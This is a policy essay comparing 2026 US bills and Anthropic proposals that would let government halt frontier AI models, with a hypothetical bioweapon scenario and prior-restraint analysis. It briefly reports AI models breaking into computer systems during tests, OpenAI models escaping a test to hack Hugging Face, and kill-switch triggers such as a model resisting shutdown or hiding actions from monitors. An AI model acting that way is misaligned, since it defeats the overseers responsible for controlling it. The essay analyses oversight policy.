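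Something similar happened when Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. It announced three incidents on 30 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is some of the best evidence for outside review, because Anthropic found its mistake while preparing for the reviewers, before they had examined anything.

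METR's October findings point to a deeper weakness in certifying that a developer took care. Such a certificate would mostly describe safeguards and training, but METR thought these had done less to keep the risk low than the models' own limits had. Anthropic could have signed an accurate statement about its precautions, and readers might have credited them with safety that came mainly from elsewhere.

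Auditors also need a standard to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies don't make standardised, verifiable claims about risk, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Researchers can't easily tell whether training has made a model better or only taught it to score well on the tests. She would rather companies published the evidence first, so that researchers can work out what the standards should be.

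Westover (2026) is more pessimistic in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. He concludes that approval would depend on disputed judgements made under heavy pressure to continue, and companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". METR's willingness to call a report inadequate is slight evidence against this, but no release depended on METR's answer, so its reviewers did not face the pressure Westover describes.

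### Models that a company uses but does not release

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, has objected that barriers to release do not restrict a company's internal use of a model. They also lengthen the period in which only the company has it. If a regulator takes six months to approve a model, the developer can use it for research during that time while customers, rivals and most outside researchers have no access.

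Anthropic's analysis supports the first part of this. The company claims that misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through internal use, where a model may work on the company's code and on its successors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. For misalignment, a release licence would therefore cover the less dangerous of the two uses. The objection is weaker for deliberate misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a pathogen usually has to wait for a release or steal the weights.

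Existing rules such as SB 53 do little to restrict companies' internal use of their own models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with such laws contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

A rule that applies before training would avoid Toner's problem, since a company can't secretly use a model it hasn't built. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, quotes Amodei's proposal that companies should have to complete a risk assessment whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. But an assessment done before training can only extrapolate from earlier models, and the August report says that abilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale.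 If METR could not find the upper limit of a finished model, nobody is likely to find it for a model that hasn't been trained yet.

An inspector can check security before training, because the computers, access rules and monitoring already exist. It would make sense to require proof of security then, tests of behaviour before internal use, and tests for misuse before release. Rules on internal use should also face a weaker free-speech objection than a release licence does, because they don't keep a model's answers from the public, so Barthold's argument about the rights of readers hardly applies.

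### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that the company had decided to require better security and alignment than it then had. It moved the start from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

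Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that the group's model estimates the pause delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the large training run is on hold.

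The 14-day wait looks more useful in this model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid automation, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm these estimates.

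Both descriptions of the training delay can be right, because six weeks can erase a good part of a company's lead and barely change when dangerous AI arrives. The forecast of two or three days also doesn't cover everything the delay might achieve. Anthropic wanted time to secure the weights, and if the new security stops a theft, the delay will have done far more good than the forecast suggests.

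Anthropic's delay is still weak evidence that voluntary restraint can replace a rule. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress. After earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Anthropic's delay was neither predictable nor verifiable. Calvin points out that the company had dropped its earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk, so it was free to train in November and chose not to. It will also decide for itself in January whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin training.

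## Bills of 2026 that would let government block a model

No American law gives anyone but Anthropic a say in whether it trains its next model. Several proposals from 2026 would give the government a say. None would require a license, so developers could still release models without permission unless the government acted to stop them. The main disagreement is whether an official could block a release alone or would have to persuade a judge first.

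None of the proposals had become law by early December, when Amodei was again asking Congress for federal rules. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas had met a "chilly reception" outside his company.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in July 2026. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

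The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Each would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the evaluator would report on whether the company's precautions are good enough, including for models used only internally. Under the bill, precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This test is close to Chief Justice Burger's formula and has the same weakness, which is that nobody can check the probability.

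An evaluator that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines catastrophic risk nearly as New York's RAISE Act does, with the same thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Help with a weapon counts only if that help isn't publicly available.

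The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a present risk of harm that is still far off. A model that might help someone make a pathogen next year poses a present risk as soon as that person can use it. A court might read the definition more narrowly, but as written it does little to limit the bill to harms that are about to happen.

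The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary decides there isn't time. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the department has to share the information it relied on and show "adequate evidence" for the order. After that, the Secretary can issue a final order, which needs a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed with a new finding.

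No court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on claims that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. It is unclear whether this exception would help a developer who accepts the law but argues that one particular order violated its right to free speech. If Commerce lets a provisional order lapse, it seems that no judge would examine the evidence, even though the order could hold back a model for more than six weeks. The whole 18-day suspension of Fable 5 would fit inside one such order. Congress would get a copy within three days, but Commerce wouldn't have to publish an order that lapsed.

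The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement. The department must prepare a technical assessment before making the finding for a final order, but only if it has published methods for doing so, which gives a Secretary who wants to avoid this requirement a reason not to publish any.

The bill's best clause for developers makes this procedure the only one. No federal official, including the president, could use another law to restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any attempt. This would close much of the gap that Commerce used in June, but not all of it, because Commerce cited a rule on foreign military intelligence in its letter about Fable 5, and a future Secretary could give a similar reason.

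The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. In exchange, the federal government would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which SB 53 does not do.

King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising bill so far because it licenses evaluators instead of writing technical standards into law. How well this works depends on the evaluators' incentives. They have a reason to be lenient because developers choose them, but they can lose their licence if a model they approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had warned about the problem. Commerce would have 180 days to write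 the licensing rules, and the largest developers could wait up to a year after the first suitable licence is issued before hiring an evaluator.

### A kill switch and a Senate draft

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the bill was introduced days after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown.

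Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the department can give that order only after a "covered incident" outside structured testing. A model causes one if it interferes with a shutdown, hides something from a monitor, escapes control, or does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Most of these require no harm at all, so a model that once concealed an action from a monitor could expose its developer to an order. But an alarming test result could not. Even the Hugging Face hack might not count, because it began in an internal evaluation. (The bill describes such tests as taking place in a controlled environment, so the department could reply that this one had stopped being a test.)

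The order has to be proportionate to the incident, but it has no end date. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request is denied if the department doesn't answer within five days. Under the 1938 drug law, by contrast, the company could go ahead if the agency didn't respond. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, apparently without waiting for the department's reply, so it could reach a judge sooner than under a provisional FRONTIER order. The bill gives outside evaluators no role and has no general clause overriding state law.

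Senate Majority Leader John Thune has been negotiating a third bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Stan reported in September that it would make developers design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. This suggests that, as in the FRONTIER Act, an official could block a release first and the company would then have to sue. The bill would also override state AI laws. By mid-September the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who would run the tests.

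### Anthropic's draft

The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted existing state rules to stay unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the framework. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill was based on the framework.

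Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found such an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

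Commerce could not stop the model based on that report. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

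Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objects that it requires the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but doesn't mention the harm of leaving it available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it would probably make a court order harder to get than now.

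Calvin is right that the list is one-sided, though a judge with evidence of a threat to more than 50 lives would hardly ignore it. The objection about evaluators is more serious. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the evaluator the company picks would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. If that evaluator is careless or too friendly, Commerce may never learn that it has a case to bring.

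Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody ever uses it. He wants courts to be able to act as quickly here as they can on urgent workplace dangers. He added that the thresholds came from California law. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers, so the complaint that 50 casualties or $1 billion is too high applies to both.

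Mowshowitz thinks the workplace comparison fails because mistakes with frontier AI may be permanent. He also points out that a judge can issue a temporary order in a workplace emergency without notifying the employer first. He wants the government to take a model down first and argue afterwards. It can already do this in practice, as it did with Fable 5, but he prefers a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court.

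It is unclear how far the draft would protect a company from another letter like the one in June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. Cimino wrote that it doesn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If he is right, Commerce could avoid the judge by using export controls again, which would make the court procedure optional for the government.

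Anthropic's account of the document has also changed. In October a spokesperson said it represented the framework's proposals and called them "sensible policies". In December Amodei said that he hadn't read it, that it was short of a formal bill, and that his team had gone beyond the intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

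Hashim sees the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after an unpredictable administration targeted it. That is probably true, but being targeted also gave Anthropic good reason to want a judge involved. That experience doesn't explain why the evaluators should be able to certify themselves.

### The letter to California

Governor Newsom signed an order in September that gave a working group two months to suggest how to strengthen California's AI safety laws, including whether to require developers to be able to switch their models off. Anthropic sent him its own suggestions on 15 October, the day before Politico published the federal draft.

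*Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the company's letter. Under its proposals, evaluators would report risks to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model if there was a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. The order could cover the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. Outside auditors would work inside the leading companies, which would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying the auditors directly. Large developers would publish risk reports at least every six months.

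Anthropic agreed that leading companies should be able to shut down their models quickly, but warned that a law only about shutdowns could give false comfort. It preferred narrower steps, such as turning off a single AI agent or cutting off one customer. In a letter five days later, OpenAI supported shutdown controls and in-house auditors but not court orders against risky models.

The letter is hard to reconcile with the federal draft, which by Hashim's account would have stopped California from creating the power that Anthropic was recommending to Newsom. The state-run fund would also remove a conflict of interest that the federal draft leaves in place. Cimino has promised to rewrite the draft's clause on state law. He mentioned evaluator standards and shutdown rules, but not court orders, as areas where states should keep a role.

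| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Trigger** | A present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident outside testing | A model the government judges unsafe | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| **Who decides** | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The government, details unsettled | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
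| **Burden of proof** | On Commerce, at its own hearing | Not stated | No text | On Commerce, in court |
| **Time limit** | 45 days, then 90 at a time | None | No text | Not reported |
| **Court review** | Only after a final order | If the company petitions | If the company sues | Before any order |
| **Outside evaluators** | Licensed, and must refer an imminent risk | No role | Still in dispute | Registered, and must report an imminent risk |
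| **State laws** | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incidents | No general override | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides similar rules, and state orders suspending a model |

### A biological risk a week before launch

Suppose one of the largest developers plans to launch a model on Monday 8 March. On 1 March its evaluator finds that the model helps novices a lot with growing a dangerous pathogen. The evaluator doesn't know whether the help would be enough for anyone to succeed. Its best guess is a one in ten chance that the release would eventually lead to an attack with more than 50 casualties. The company thinks its safeguards are adequate and wants to go ahead.

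Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator can't stop the launch planned for 8 March. It can recommend changes, and the company has to answer, but rejecting the advice doesn't appear to be a violation. If the evaluator considers the risk imminent, it must tell the Secretary by 4 March. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on 5 March. If the company asked for a hearing that day, the Secretary would have until 4 April to rule. A final order issued then would last until 3 July, delaying the launch by almost four months, and the Secretary could renew it. The company couldn't contest the evidence before a judge until 4 April. If the Secretary did nothing, the model would go on sale on 8 March.

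The AI Kill Switch Act would not let anyone stop this launch, because a test result does not count as an incident. If a criminal later used the model to start an epidemic, Homeland Security might be able to order a shutdown, but it would first have to show that unintended conduct by the model, and not just the criminal's actions, caused the deaths.

The Senate draft would presumably let the government block the release and leave the company to sue, but without a text, it is impossible to say how long the block would last.

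Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator might also report on 4 March, a Thursday. Commerce would then have until Monday to write its case and convince a judge, and if it failed, the company could launch. The judge might well agree that the risk was serious but still refuse an order because it wasn't imminent. An attacker would need months to get materials and do the laboratory work. Anthropic's proposal for California has the same problem, with the attorney general in Commerce's place.

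Under existing law, Commerce could try to stop the launch by sending an export control letter on 1 March, with no end date. Its legal authority would be doubtful, as it was with Fable 5. This may be the fastest way to stop the model, and it gives the company the least protection.

### If a judge has to act first

The *Freedman* safeguards put the burden of proof on the censor, allow only a brief restraint before a court rules, and require the court to rule promptly. Courts might not apply these safeguards to AI models at all, though they might in the biological example, because the danger there lies in what the model would write.

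Anthropic's draft easily satisfies the first two conditions, since Commerce has to prove its case and the company can release the model until a judge forbids it. It satisfies the third only if the judge rules quickly. The draft protects developers more than *Freedman* protected cinema owners, because the Supreme Court allowed a brief restraint before a judge had ruled.

The FRONTIER Act would probably fail if a court treated its orders as prior restraints on speech. Commerce has the burden of proof only at its own hearing, before an officer whom the Secretary may choose. To get a judge's review, the company has to sue, and the judge can overturn a final order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful. The 45 days before any review is also close to the 50 to 57 days that the Supreme Court rejected in 1968 in Chicago's film ordinance. The bill would have a much better chance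 if a court saw the order as a restriction on a product or on conduct, because it defines the danger, requires written reasons and allows review of final orders. Its weakest point would still be the provisional order, which may never come before a judge.

The Kill Switch Act meets none of the three conditions. It doesn't say who has to prove what, sets no limit on the order and gives the appeals court no deadline. But it mostly applies after a model has done something, such as resisting a shutdown, so a court is less likely to treat the order as censorship. The Senate draft can't be checked against the conditions without a text, but a company that has to sue to undo a block is in much the same position as Maryland's film exhibitors were.

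Requiring a judge's consent first need not take long. In 1979 the government got an order against the *Daily Californian* on a Saturday. The greater drawback is that the government would be less able to act on uncertain evidence. In the illustrative numbers used earlier for AI review, a month's delay costs $0.4 billion and a dangerous model does $100 billion of harm. A 45-day hold then costs $0.6 billion, so it is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.6 per cent chance of preventing the harm. A judge who must find the harm more likely than not would refuse any order where the risk was below 50 per cent. The example's one in ten risk is well above the first threshold and well below the second.

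The gap shrinks if the judge only has to find that a serious risk exists, because Commerce might be able to prove a one-in-ten risk convincingly. The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft makes this reading harder to defend but doesn't rule it out.

Letting an official act before a judge rules matters most for open-weight models, because a later order can't recall the weights. If the model runs on the company's servers, criminals would lose access once the judge ruled, but a two-week wait would give them two weeks to get what they want.

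However, a judge offers better protection from an official with a grudge. The FRONTIER Act would give the power to block a model to the Secretary whose department suspended Fable 5. The bill forbids a second provisional order against the same release unless the facts have materially changed, but each new model is a new release. A Secretary who disliked a company could therefore delay each of its models by up to 45 days and let every order lapse before a judge could review it. Those delays would matter because rivals launch models every few months.

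*Freedman* leaves room for a compromise that none of these proposals adopts. Commerce could have the power to stop a launch for seven days. The order would lapse unless the department went to court in that time, and the judge would then have 14 days to rule. In the example, Commerce could act on 5 March and would need to convince a judge by 26 March. If Commerce was wrong, the company would lose at most 18 days, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but a judge would have examined the evidence. Two weeks is very little time for a judge to understand a disputed test of a new model, which is the difficulty Burger raised about the Pentagon Papers. The court would probably need its own technical experts, like the panel Judge Warren offered in the hydrogen bomb case.
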